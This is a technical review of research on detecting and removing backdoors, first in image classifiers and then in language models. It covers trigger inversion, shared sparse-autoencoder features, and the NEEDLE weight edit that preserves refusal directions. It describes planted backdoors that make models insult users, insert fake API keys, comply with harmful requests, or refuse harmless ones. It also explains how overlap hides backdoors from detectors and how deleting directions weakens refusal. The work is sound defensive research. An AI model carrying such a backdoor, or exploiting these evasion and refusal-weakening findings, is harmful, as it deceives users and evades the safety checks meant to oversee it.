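The evidence that these backdoors are visible in the weights is limited. Xu, Liu and colleagues count every repair that changes weights as a defence in "parameter space", but fine-tuning can erase a backdoor without locating it. Only Lipschitz pruning looks for the backdoor using the weights alone. It found SSDT and DFST but failed against Adaptive-Blend, leaving attack success at 99.6% and clean accuracy almost unchanged.

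The result is also weaker on larger images. On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, SSDT kept an attack success rate of 76% after sharpness-aware fine-tuning and 94% after Lipschitz pruning, though adversarial unlearning reduced it to 22%. These rates are all multiples of 2%, so they were probably measured on the 50 test images of a single class. The researchers shortened the sharpness-aware fine-tuning for this test because its default schedule reduced clean accuracy to 46.5%. The shortened version reduced the attack success rates of BadNets and Blend to about 2% or less.

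Xu, Liu and colleagues also built an attack that spreads the backdoor over many neurons, and it withstood the repairs better than the other 12 attacks.

### How a few neurons can change a lot

To explain why the repairs worked, the researchers measured each neuron's trigger-activated change, which is the average difference between the neuron's output on a clean image and its output on the same image with the trigger:

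TAC_k = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖f_k(xᵢ) − f_k(xᵢ′)‖.

Here f_k is the output of neuron k, xᵢ is a clean image and xᵢ′ is its triggered copy. A "neuron" here means a channel of a convolutional layer. Its output is a small grid of numbers, which is why the formula uses a norm. Computing the measure requires the real trigger, so it is a research tool and not a defence.

In backdoored models, some of the 512 neurons near the end of the network changed far more than neurons in a clean model. The researchers then set the weights of the most affected neurons to zero. For each of ten attacks, they found a cut-off at which attack success was low and clean accuracy was still high.

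A trigger can change a few neurons by a large amount and still produce representations that overlap with those of clean images, because the two measurements use different comparisons. Clustering compares a triggered dog with clean aeroplanes, while trigger-activated change compares it with the same dog without the trigger. Suppose ten of the 512 neurons distinguish aeroplanes from dogs, with outputs of about 5 for aeroplanes and 0 for dogs. To make a dog blend in with the aeroplanes, the trigger has to raise all ten to about 5. If it leaves the other 502 unchanged, no clustering algorithm will pick out the dog, but the trigger-activated change is about 5 for each of the ten neurons and 0 for the rest.

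In this example, deleting the ten neurons would also ruin the network's ability to recognise aeroplanes. A large trigger-activated change therefore shows which neurons the trigger acts on, but not whether the clean task needs them. The pruning test checks this for the ten attacks, because a network that could no longer recognise one CIFAR-10 class would have lost about ten points of accuracy. A defender can't use the test directly, since ranking the neurons required the real trigger.

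Faint triggers may make a backdoor easier to find inside the network. After the four kinds of pruning, attack success averaged 3% for WaNet, which warps the image, and 7% for Bpp, which slightly reduces its colour depth, but 34% for BadNets, which adds a visible patch. Xu, Liu and colleagues conjecture that triggers that change the pixels less need more influential features to have the same effect.

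### Estimating the change from clean images

*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, from November 2025, tries to recover the change without the trigger. It works only on the last hidden layer, where the effects of earlier layers accumulate, and it treats the change as a single shift that the trigger adds to every image's representation. The repair has three steps:

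1. For each class, find the smallest shift that would make the final classifier assign every clean image to that class.
2. Compare the lengths of these shifts. An unusually short one marks the suspected target class.
3. Fine-tune the network on clean images so that it gives the correct label both with and without the suspected class's shift.

The first step is a convex quadratic problem, meaning that it has a bowl-shaped objective and linear constraints, so a standard solver finds the best answer reliably. Let rᵢ be the representation of clean image i, let w_k be the classifier's weights for class k, and ignore the classifier's constant terms. The method minimises

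½‖s‖² subject to (w_k − w_j)ᵀ(rᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j.

Each constraint requires class k to score at least as high as class j on the shifted image. For a given j, only the hardest image to move matters, because a shift that works for that image works for all the others. With ten classes and 2,500 clean images, this reduces 22,500 constraints to nine.

With two classes, if w_k − w_j is (3, 4) and the hardest image falls short by 10, the smallest sufficient shift is (1.2, 1.6), because 3 × 1.2 + 4 × 1.6 = 10. This shift has length 2. With more classes, the smallest shift is a weighted sum of the differences w_k − w_j, with no negative weights. The estimate can therefore contain only directions that the final classifier uses. If the real trigger also changes the representation in other directions, this method won't recover that part of the change.

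The second step assumes that training a backdoor pulls the target class's boundary towards the clean images of other classes. In the paper's tests of six backdoors on each of three datasets, the target class had the shortest shift all 18 times. On CIFAR-10, that shift was 2.4 to 2.9 standard deviations shorter than the average for all classes. The next shortest was at most 0.6 standard deviations below average, and the shortest in a clean model was 1.5 below.

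| Dataset | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.7% → 2.4% | 93.7% → 92.2% |
| Traffic signs | 99.0% → 2.4% | 94.2% → 93.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 99.8% → 0.4% | 62.2% → 58.9% |

These averages are for the six backdoors, none of which is designed to hide in the representations. WaNet and two others only make the trigger hard to see. The paper cites attacks that hide triggered inputs among clean ones as a growing difficulty for defenders, but its experiments don't show whether the repair works against them.

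The second step in particular might not reveal the target class of a strongly overlapping backdoor. If triggered dogs already have the representations of aeroplanes, the final classifier can label them as aeroplanes without moving any boundary. It could be identical to a clean network's classifier, in which case the target class's shift would not be unusually short.

The repair may still work if the defender fails to identify the target class. In one test, the defender skipped the second step and used the shift of a randomly chosen class at each training step. Attack success on CIFAR-10 still fell to 4.7%, but clean accuracy was 1.6 points lower than with the full method, and 5.1 points lower on Tiny-ImageNet. For a strongly overlapping backdoor, the third step may also cause trouble, because it requires the classifier to separate shifted dogs from real aeroplanes. The earlier layers have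 to change more when the two are closer together.

Knowing roughly which neurons the trigger affects was not enough to remove the backdoor by pruning. On CIFAR-10, deleting the neurons with the largest estimated changes left an average attack success rate of 46%. Fine-tuning afterwards raised the average to 48%, and the success rate of *BadNets* rose from 38% back to 100%. Xu, Liu and colleagues had pruned successfully, but they used the real trigger.

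### Why trigger inversion may confuse the backdoor with the task

Trigger inversion searches for a change that makes the network assign images to a suspected class. If that class is aeroplanes, a backdoor trigger does this, but so does anything that makes a dog look more like an aeroplane, so the search needs a rule for telling the two apart. Neural Cleanse, which missed the entangled watermark, uses the size of the change. Later methods look for features that belong to the backdoor, and overlap could be a serious obstacle for them. If the backdoor works through the features of real aeroplanes, the search may return wings and sky. Training the network to ignore those features would then damage the clean task and might leave the backdoor in place.

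*Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) introduces FeatureRE, a detection method that assumes backdoor features are perpendicular to ordinary ones. Under this assumption, certain neurons take the same values in every triggered image, whatever else the image contains. Triggered representations a then satisfy m ⊙ a = m ⊙ t, where the mask m selects the neurons, t holds their values, and ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. FeatureRE trains an image generator and adjusts the mask at the same time. The generator may change each image only slightly, the selected neurons must barely vary between the changed images, and the mask may select at most 5% of the features. FeatureRE reports a backdoor if the model assigns more than 80% of clean representations to the suspected class once the values it found are inserted into them.

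With ten clean images per class, FeatureRE classified 93% of models correctly as clean or backdoored. Wang and colleagues also tested it against an attacker who penalises the perpendicular arrangement during training. Detection accuracy fell from 98% to 65%, where guessing would give 50%, so this kind of overlap hides a backdoor from FeatureRE. But the attacker's network had lower clean accuracy than an ordinary *BadNets* network (87.4% against 94.3%) and lower attack success (93.7% against 100%). Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation that mixing the two kinds of feature must harm the task or the backdoor. One attack isn't enough to establish that. Adaptive-Blend gets its triggered images close to clean ones while losing only about half a point of accuracy.

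Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, reverse the order of the search. A defender has clean images but knows nothing about the trigger, so their method, BTI-DBF, finds the ordinary features first:

1. Give every feature in the last convolutional layer a weight between 0 and 1. Adjust these weights so that the network classifies clean images correctly from the weighted features and incorrectly from what remains.
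2. Train a generator that changes images slightly, keeping the ordinary features as they were and altering the remaining ones as much as possible.

The changed images should then contain something like the trigger. The defender doesn't have to repeat the search for every class, and the search took about a minute, less than a twentieth of the time one earlier method took.

On CIFAR-10, the network assigned images from BTI-DBF's generator to the attacker's target class in 98% to 100% of trials for six backdoors. Without BTI-DBF's first step, the rate was between 22% and 68%. FeatureRE's rate was 82% to 92% for three of the six backdoors and 22% or less for the others, including WaNet. The FeatureRE paper had reported 93% detection accuracy for WaNet, but that figure measured only how accurately the method judged whether a model contained a backdoor, not whether the generated images led to the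 right class.

BTI-DBF doesn't require triggered and clean images to form separate clusters, but it assumes that the backdoor uses features the clean task doesn't need, and it searches for those features one coordinate at a time. If the backdoor and the task use the same neurons in perpendicular patterns, the first step will class those neurons as ordinary. The second step will then hold them fixed, even though the trigger works by changing them.

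Xu, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends to some extent on separation, and they tested two attacks that reduce it. One was Adaptive-Blend, and the other was a version of *BadNets* that they fine-tuned so that the supposed backdoor features could also classify clean images. The table gives the results of using the generated images to remove the backdoor through training.

| Backdoor | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
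|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | 99.9% → 1.4% | 92.8% → 92.0% |
| Modified *BadNets* | 100% → 0.8% | 92.5% → 91.1% |
| Blend | 97.3% → 7.9% | 93.1% → 91.6% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 81.5% → 1.9% | 94.7% → 92.3% |

Overlap did not stop the repair, though it may have slightly increased the accuracy loss. Accuracy fell by 0.6 to 0.9 points more for each overlapping backdoor than for its ordinary version, but differences that small could easily come from chance, and there was no clean network for comparison. These figures measure removal, which can succeed even if the generated trigger only loosely resembles the real one. For instance, FeatureRE rarely generated images that led to WaNet's target class, yet it cut WaNet's attack success to almost zero.

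In tests by Xu, Liu and colleagues, the same repair reduced Adaptive-Blend to 7.1% but left ordinary Blend at 100%, so it failed on the backdoor that isn't designed to hide. Earlier, a different inversion method had removed Adaptive-Patch but barely weakened either kind of Blend. The type of trigger, whether a patch or a faint pattern over the whole image, seems to matter at least as much as overlap.

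Inversion has worked better in later layers, which also suggests that resemblance to the target class isn't the main obstacle. If it were, earlier layers should work better, because a triggered dog still looks like a dog there. Xu, Huang and colleagues identified the target class of WaNet in 20% of trials using the 11th layer and in all of them using the last convolutional layer. FeatureRE's average accuracy rose from 86.5% at the 9th layer to 94.8% at the last. Both tests used backdoors that weren't designed to overlap, so the pattern might change for those that were.

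### Features that different language-model backdoors share

The methods above look for one backdoor at a time. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) asked whether different backdoors in language models use the same internal features. If they do, a defender could find an unknown backdoor by studying a known one.

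Researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They fed the same triggered prompts to a clean model and a backdoored one and recorded which features differed most on average. Because the prompts were identical, the differences had to come from the changed weights. They did this for three backdoors in Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model. One made the model comply with harmful requests, another locked it until the user gave a password, and the third made it print a threatening slogan. Five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of these backdoors.

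Mahmoud and colleagues then added or subtracted each feature's direction in the activations of models with other backdoors. The table compares the best result from any of the five features, a choice that makes the features look better, with the result from a simpler direction. This simpler direction is the average triggered activation minus the average clean activation for a single backdoor. The first number in each cell is the reduction in attack success from suppressing the direction on triggered prompts. The second is how often amplifying it on clean prompts produced the backdoor's behaviour.

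| Backdoor | Best of five features | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 100%, 39% | 77%, 26% |
| Harmful advice for one country | 81%, 78% | 39%, 68% |
| Wrong sentiment labels, by fine-tuning | 96%, 91% | 0%, 61% |
| Wrong sentiment labels, by weight editing | 42%, 30% | 2%, 20% |

So these features also affect backdoors that weren't used to select them, but no single feature worked everywhere. Suppressing one feature stopped the refusals completely but did not reduce the wrong sentiment labels from fine-tuning, even though amplifying it on clean prompts produced those labels 71% of the time. Transfer was also weak when the attacker had edited the weights directly. One possible reason is that the five features came from comparing a backdoored model with its original, so some of them may reflect fine-tuning in general. A model fine-tuned on similar data without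 a backdoor would have been a better reference.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell triggered prompts from clean ones using ten features taken from the harmful-compliance backdoor alone. The classifier transferred to other backdoors and models without retraining and outperformed detectors based on raw activations or on changes in the weights. To prevent backdoors, they also removed the shared features from the activations during fine-tuning. This substantially reduced the backdoors' success, and the defender needed neither the triggers nor examples of the poisoned data. However, this method requires control of the fine-tuning, so it doesn't repair a model that already has a backdoor.

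Sharing a direction with other backdoors is different from sharing one with the clean task. A defender can remove several backdoors at once by deleting a direction they share, with little damage if ordinary behaviour doesn't depend on it. If a backdoor instead uses a direction that the task depends on and no other backdoor uses, a detector trained on known backdoors may miss it, and deleting the direction will damage the model's performance on the task.

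The five features could belong to either group. Mahmoud and colleagues used autoencoders that others had trained for these model families, so ordinary models probably have these features too. That suggests some overlap with normal behaviour, but a model can have a feature without needing it for a particular task. The steering tests suppressed the features on triggered prompts and amplified them on clean ones. Suppressing them on clean prompts would be needed to measure how much the clean task depends on them.

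### Which detectors overlap defeats

Two other groups of detectors do not look for clusters, and overlap weakened both. The first checks whether an input keeps its label when the defender scales something up, such as the pixel values or some of the network's weights. In tests by Xu, Liu and colleagues, the weight check's AUC for separating backdoored inputs from clean ones fell from 1.00 on ordinary Blend to 0.87 on Adaptive-Blend. The pixel check's AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.76. A label that depends on both the trigger and the rest of the image is presumably less stable than one that depends on the trigger alone.

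The other approach, confusion training, searches the training data. The defender trains a network on the suspect data mixed with clean images that have random labels. The random labels destroy the connection between ordinary features and classes but leave the connection between the trigger and the target class, so the defender flags images whose labels the network can still predict. With 150 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, this found all of the *BadNets* images and 86 of the Adaptive-Patch images, though in the Adaptive-Patch test it also wrongly flagged 7.7% of the clean data. With 500 poisoned images, it found 494 from Adaptive-Patch. Even 86 out of 150 is a far larger share than Qi and colleagues' four filters had caught.

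The table combines these results with those for the detectors in earlier sections.

| Detector | Effect of overlap with clean inputs |
|---|---|
| Clustering and outlier filters on one layer | Usually hides the backdoor, if the attacker poisons few examples |
| Detectors that follow an input through many layers | Makes little difference if the attacker only poisons data, but can hide the backdoor if the attacker controls training |
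| Comparison of an image with what its representation encodes | Exposes the backdoor |
| Inspection of the weights alone | Varies: Lipschitz pruning found SSDT and DFST on CIFAR-10 but missed Adaptive-Blend |
| Trigger-activated change, with the real trigger | Exposes the backdoor, because moving an image into another class takes a large change |
| Trigger-activated change, estimated from clean images | Untested, but strong overlap could hide the target class |
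| Trigger inversion | Hides the backdoor from FeatureRE, but makes little difference to removal with BTI-DBF |
| Consistency checks on inputs | Partly hides the backdoor |
| Confusion training | Partly hides the backdoor at low poisoning rates |
| Features shared between language-model backdoors | Untested for backdoors that aim to overlap with the task |

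## A backdoor direction that overlaps with refusal in language models

Kim and colleagues tested how removing individual backdoors from language models affects the models' ordinary behaviour. When they deleted a backdoor's direction from a model's weights, the backdoor almost disappeared and the model stayed about as capable as before, but it complied with many more harmful requests.

Kim and colleagues planted the backdoors by fine-tuning on poisoned examples, with no extra loss term to tie them to refusal. If the backdoors and refusal share directions, the overlap arose without anyone training for it.

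The experiments used two small open-weight chat models, Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 (Gemma and Qwen below), and three kinds of backdoor. One makes the model reply "You are stupid!", another makes it decline harmless requests with a stock apology, and the third makes it insert a fake API key into code. The trigger is either the word "BadMagic" or a line giving the current year, so there are six attacks per model.

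### Estimating the backdoor and refusal directions

Kim and colleagues estimate the backdoor direction b at each layer in the usual way, from the difference between average triggered and ordinary activations. They use 100 prompts, each with and without the trigger, and average over all tokens in the model's answers. They then remove the difference's component along the average ordinary activation and scale the result to length one.

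Kim and colleagues estimate b by averaging over the whole answer, and this choice matters. On Gemma's insult backdoor, deleting a direction estimated from the last token of the prompt left attack success at 100%, while deleting one estimated from all the tokens of the answer lowered it to 5.5%. So b seems to describe mainly what the model does once the trigger has worked. When they translated b into words, the insult backdoor gave "stupid" and "idiots", and the code backdoor gave "KEY" and "PRIVATE", along with fragments of the trigger.

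Recognising a trigger and acting on it can be separate processes. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models that switch from English to French or German when the prompt contains a trigger. Some internal features detect the trigger, others carry the signal forward, and later ones track the output language. Features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly did not necessarily control the behaviour. A single direction per layer may therefore be enough to stop a backdoor, even if it does not describe all of the backdoor's parts.

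A single direction also doesn't fully describe refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that deleting one direction from a model's weights could suppress refusal. But *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal.

Kim and colleagues define the refusal subspace as the span of four directions. They collect 100 pairs of responses to harmful prompts, each with one refusal and one compliant answer from the same category of harm. To get the main refusal direction, they take the average difference between the two and remove the part that lies along the midpoint of the two averages. They then use singular value decomposition on how individual pairs depart from the average difference to find the three directions along which the pairs vary most. The four directions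 are perpendicular unit vectors and form the columns of a matrix R.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the three extra directions affect refusal or only capture unrelated differences in topic or style. They deleted the three directions from the activations of one middle layer while Gemma responded to harmful prompts it had previously refused. Refusals dropped from 95% to 27%. Deleting only the main direction lowered them to 48%, and deleting all four lowered them to 18%. Equally large changes in random directions also reduced refusals, but only to between 56% and 92%. The extra directions evidently matter for refusal, at least in the layer tested.

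### How much of the backdoor lies in the refusal subspace

The overlap between b and R is the length of b's projection onto the subspace, ‖Rᵀb‖. This equals the highest cosine between b and any direction in the subspace. The table gives the average overlap across the layers that Kim and colleagues edited, first for the main refusal direction and then for all four.

| Backdoor | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
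| Insults | 0.11 → 0.40 | 0.29 → 0.59 |
| API key in code | 0.09 → 0.19 | 0.07 → 0.17 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.51 → 0.62 | 0.66 → 0.86 |

Squaring these cosines gives the approximate share of b's squared length that lies in the subspace. For the insult backdoor on Qwen, the main direction accounts for about 8% and all four directions together for about 35%. Going from four directions to ten raised the cosine by only 0.03 to 0.11.

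Both models have 2,560 activations per layer, so a random direction would have a cosine of about 0.04 with a four-dimensional subspace. Every backdoor in the table has a cosine well above that, but two unrelated behaviours could too. Activations in a trained model vary much more along some directions than others, and both behaviours may simply use the directions with the most variation.

The overlap seems to depend on what the backdoor makes the model do. The backdoor that makes the model refuse overlaps most with refusal. The one that makes it produce an insult comes second, perhaps because an insult is another way of not helping. Writing an API key into otherwise normal code has little to do with declining a request, and only 3% to 4% of that backdoor's squared length lies in the refusal subspace. This sharing is more limited than it would be if every backdoor became tied to safety.

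Overlap with refusal also occurs without backdoors. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) studied steering vectors, which are directions that people add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, such as making it more open or more inclined to hallucinate. The behaviours they chose had no explicit connection to refusal. In five of six models, the cosine between a steering vector and the main refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in how steering affected one type of jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals. The smallest model showed no such relationship. Some vectors weakened refusal and others strengthened it.

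In other backdoors, the overlap follows from the attacker's goal. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that triggers make the model's internal representations of harmful prompts resemble those of harmless ones. These backdoors are meant to elicit harmful answers, so they have to act on whatever the model uses to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, which a backdoor that produces insults or API keys doesn't need to do.

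### What plain deletion does to refusal

In a language model, each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. Plain deletion replaces every matrix W that writes to this stream in the chosen layers with W − bbᵀW, so those layers can no longer write anything along b. The 2024 refusal paper used the same operation, with the refusal direction in place of b, to stop models from refusing.

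The next table compares plain deletion with edits that protect one or four refusal directions, using Gemma's insult backdoor with the "BadMagic" trigger. The full method also corrects for changes that build up from layer to layer. Capability is the average score on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. The loss is relative to the backdoored model.

| Edit | Attack success | Capability lost | Rise in harmful responses |
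|---|---|---|---|
| Plain deletion | 5.5% | 0.26% | 14.01 points |
| Protect the main refusal direction | 2.0% | 0.67% | 11.62 points |
| Protect four directions, no correction | 2.0% | −0.31% | 6.70 points |
| Full method | 3.0% | 0.21% | 5.83 points |

All four edits nearly eliminated the backdoor and changed capability by less than 1%. But plain deletion caused about 105 additional harmful responses on a test of 749 harmful prompts, compared with 87 when the edit protected one refusal direction and 44 with the full method. A defender who checked only the backdoor and capability would have had no reason to avoid plain deletion.

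Plain deletion of the same backdoor had a similar effect in Qwen, raising harmful responses by 12.77 points, compared with 3.96 for the full method. Qwen's backdoor overlapped more with refusal than Gemma's did, so if overlap alone determined the increase, it should have been larger in Qwen. The two models may differ in how much refusal they can lose before they start to comply.

Gemma's insult model refused weakly even before any edit, giving harmful responses to 47.5% of the test prompts. Its fine-tuning data consisted of insults and ordinary answers, with no separate refusals to maintain its safety training. The fine-tuning data for the backdoors that refuse harmless requests included 500 proper refusals of harmful ones, and those models gave harmful responses to only 1% to 7% of the prompts. The same deletion might do less damage to a model with firmer refusals.

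### Deriving an edit that leaves refusal alone

Kim and colleagues call their method NEEDLE. At each layer it looks for a new matrix W* that meets two conditions:

- It writes nothing along the backdoor direction: bᵀW* = 0.
- It writes exactly what it did before along the refusal directions: RᵀW* = RᵀW.

The edited matrix is W* = W + Δ. The first condition requires bᵀΔ = −bᵀW. The second requires RᵀΔ = 0, so every column of Δ is perpendicular to the refusal subspace.

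Now split b into the part inside the refusal subspace, RRᵀb, and the part outside it:

u = (I − RRᵀ)b.

Only u is available for the edit. The columns of Δ are perpendicular to the subspace, so the part of b inside it contributes nothing to bᵀΔ, and bᵀΔ equals uᵀΔ. The smallest Δ that gives the required result points entirely along u:

Δ = −u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖².

Δ satisfies both conditions. Since u is perpendicular to every column of R, RᵀΔ = 0. Since bᵀu = ‖u‖², bᵀΔ = −bᵀW, which cancels the layer's original output along b. This works whenever u isn't zero, even if most of b lies in the refusal subspace. If u is zero, b lies entirely inside the subspace, and no edit can satisfy both conditions unless the layer already had no output along b.

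The constrained edit gets larger as u gets shorter. Plain deletion changes the weights by ‖bᵀW‖, and the constrained edit changes them by ‖bᵀW‖/‖u‖. If 36% of b's squared length lies in the refusal subspace, ‖u‖ is √0.64 = 0.8, and the constrained edit is 1.25 times as large as plain deletion. At 98%, ‖u‖ is about 0.14, and the constrained edit is about 7 times as large.

A two-coordinate example shows where the extra size goes. Let the refusal direction be (1, 0) and the backdoor direction b be (0.6, 0.8), so that u = (0, 0.8). On a harmful prompt without a trigger, suppose a layer writes (1, 0), which is pure refusal. Plain deletion turns this into (0.64, −0.48), so refusal keeps only 1 − c² of its strength, as in the earlier example of a shared direction. The constrained edit turns it into (1, −0.75), which keeps refusal at full strength and leaves nothing along b, because 0.6 × 1 − 0.8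 × 0.75 = 0. But the layer now writes −0.75 in the second coordinate, where it used to write 0, and this may damage any other ability that depends on that coordinate.

For the insult backdoors, the average overlaps imply an edit about 1.1 times as large as plain deletion on Gemma and 1.2 times as large on Qwen. The edit therefore disturbs the model only slightly more than plain deletion would, so the low capability losses are unsurprising.

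Much of the harm from plain deletion probably came from the backdoor direction's overlap with the refusal subspace. The edit that protects four directions is slightly larger than plain deletion, yet it raised harmful responses by less than half as much, and the two edits differ in what they do to that subspace. The size of the edit may still explain some of the harm, since random changes to activations also weakened refusal to some extent. Comparing the two edits gives stronger evidence that the backdoor and refusal share features than a cosine similarity does, though the evidence comes from a single trained model.

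The guarantee applies only to one layer at a time. Edits to early layers change what later layers receive, so a later layer can produce a different refusal signal even though its own edit protects R. Kim and colleagues therefore edit layers 12 to 34 in order. After each edit, they rerun the partly edited model on stored responses and measure how far its refusal signal has drifted from the original. They then fit a small correction to one of the layer's matrices to restore the signal, using ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. They restrict this correction to directions perpendicular to b so that it can't reintroduce the backdoor.

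In the Gemma test, this correction lowered the rise in harmful responses only slightly, from 6.70 to 5.83 points, or about seven prompts. Editing all 34 layers reduced the rise to 2.08 points and attack success to zero, but capability fell by 4.05%. Kim and colleagues chose to edit the middle and late layers to avoid that loss.

Some of the remaining harm may come from refusal directions outside the chosen four. Similarly, when Li and colleagues removed the main refusal direction from their steering vectors, the effect on jailbreaks typically fell by only 15% to 25%. They suggest that refusal occupies more dimensions than the one they removed, and that later layers can regenerate a refusal component even when the added vector has none.

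Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, search for the single direction whose removal from a steering vector best restores refusal, instead of choosing refusal directions in advance. The edited vector must keep its intended effect and must not cause more refusals of harmless requests. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering raised the average jailbreak success rate from 9.0% to 26.8%. Removing the standard refusal direction from the vector lowered the rate to 18.8%, while removing the direction they found lowered it to 7.5%. The component that weakened safety was therefore largely separable from the one that produced the intended behaviour. A similar search might improve on a fixed R for backdoors, but Li and Kasneci tested only steering vectors.

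### Comparison with fine-tuning

Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with four repairs based on fine-tuning. The first trains on 100 ordinary examples. Overwrite fine-tuning uses the same examples but adds the known trigger to each prompt and keeps the normal answer. CROW penalises abrupt changes in the direction of activations between consecutive layers. BD-VAX, from Li and Kim's *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (2026), doesn't require the trigger. The version tested here creates pairs of clean and backdoored copies of the model with made-up triggers and compares their weights to find suspicious components. It then suppresses these components and fine-tunes the model.

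Each cell gives attack success, the relative change in capability, and the percentage-point change in harmful responses, all averaged over six attacks.

| Repair | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.50% | 99.08% |
| NEEDLE | 1.67%, −0.5%, +4.0 | 5.00%, −0.7%, −3.7 |
| Clean fine-tuning | 69.25%, +0.8%, +1.4 | 65.42%, +2.0%, −2.4 |
| Overwrite fine-tuning | 29.42%, +0.7%, +6.0 | 29.58%, +1.9%, +3.4 |
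| CROW | 5.00%, −14.8%, +19.8 | 63.25%, −4.5%, +3.6 |
| BD-VAX | 37.58%, +1.6%, +6.5 | 27.75%, +3.9%, +1.4 |

NEEDLE had the lowest attack success on both models. Only CROW on Gemma came close, and it did far more damage to capability and refusal. NEEDLE also changed the models' next-token probabilities on clean prompts much less than fine-tuning did. Its average KL divergence, a measure of that change, was 0.03 on Gemma and 0.11 on Qwen, while the other repairs ranged from 0.38 to 0.73.

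Qwen's average improvement in safety comes almost entirely from one attack, the insult backdoor triggered by the year. NEEDLE lowered harmful responses there by 28.52 points, from 57.0% to 28.5%. All four fine-tuning repairs also lowered them by about 20 points or more on the model with this backdoor, so the drop is not specific to protecting refusal. Over the other five attacks, NEEDLE raised harmful responses by an average of 1.2 points.

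Second, much of NEEDLE's advantage over overwrite fine-tuning comes from the code backdoor. NEEDLE cut that backdoor's success rate to zero in all four tests, while overwrite fine-tuning left it between 84% and 92%. This backdoor activates only when a triggered prompt also asks for code, and the training data paired triggered prompts on other subjects with normal answers. Kim and colleagues estimated b from coding prompts, but their overwrite fine-tuning used general instructions, most of which probably never activated the backdoor. Overwrite fine-tuning might have done much better with coding examples.

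Overwrite fine-tuning removed the other two kinds of backdoor more thoroughly than NEEDLE did. It left an average attack success rate of 0.3% on Gemma and 0.5% on Qwen, compared with 2.5% and 7.5% for NEEDLE. On the insult backdoors, it raised harmful responses by at most 3 points and sometimes reduced them sharply. On the backdoors that refuse harmless requests, it raised harmful responses by 12 to 19 points, while NEEDLE raised them by 2 to 9.

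These success rates depend on how the researchers recognise the attacker's behaviour. A replication posted on LessWrong, *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, tested another repair, which subtracts a backdoor vector from a model's activations. The backdoor made Llama-2-7B-Chat give a fixed refusal. The repair seemed 95% effective when measured by checking for that exact sentence, but at most 46% effective when measured by counting good answers. In one version, almost 70% of the answers were the same slightly reworded refusal.

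Kim and colleagues count any response that contains expressions such as "sorry" or "as an AI" as a refusal, so their check would still catch most rewordings. Their check for the code backdoor is narrower. It looks for the exact API key, so it would miss a model that inserted a slightly different key. The zeros for that backdoor are therefore less certain, although the models' scores on two coding tests stayed close to their earlier levels.

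### Backdoors that make the model refuse

NEEDLE was least effective against the backdoors that make a model refuse harmless requests. On Qwen, it left their success rates at 11.5% and 15.5%, depending on the trigger. On Gemma, it removed one completely and left the other at 6.5%.

Kim and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a triggered answer is itself a refusal. The direction that separates it from an ordinary answer therefore largely coincides with the directions the method is supposed to protect. Deleting all of that direction would weaken refusals of harmful requests, but protecting it would leave part of the backdoor working.

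The researchers changed how they estimate b for these backdoors because comparing a triggered refusal with an ordinary answer would mostly measure refusal. They run the ordinary answer to each prompt through the model twice, once after the plain prompt and once after the triggered one, so only the trigger differs. Qwen's overlap of 0.86 appears to come from the original comparison, so the direction they actually deleted may overlap less with refusal.

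They also use the correction step against the backdoor. They fit it to lower the refusal signal on triggered prompts to its level without the trigger, while keeping the original signal on harmful prompts. In plots of Gemma's later layers, triggered and harmful prompts had refusal signals of similar strength before the edit but were separated along b. After the edit, triggered prompts were back among the ordinary ones, while harmful prompts kept their refusal signal.

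Overlap may not be the only difficulty. When the answers are identical, the trigger changes the activations much less. The signal Kim and colleagues use to estimate b was 100 to 10,000 times weaker for Gemma's refusal backdoor than for its insult backdoor. A less accurate estimate could leave part of the backdoor in place even if nothing needed protecting. They don't report an experiment that distinguishes these two explanations.

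### What the defender has to know

A defender using NEEDLE must know the trigger and the rule for inserting it in order to create triggered copies of ordinary prompts. A scanner can sometimes find this information. The scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) gives a suspect model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue in 510 different ways. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples in these outputs. The scanner collects strings that recur and tests which ones change the model's behaviour. It detected 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed output and raised no false alarms on clean models. For backdoors that insert vulnerabilities into code, it recovered much or all of the trigger in four of six models.

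Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, but it may not be enough to estimate b accurately. Kim and colleagues used the exact trigger throughout. In one of Bullwinkel and colleagues' tests, the scanner found a string that activated the backdoor but looked nothing like the real trigger. It is an open question whether deleting a direction estimated from such a string would also disable the real trigger.

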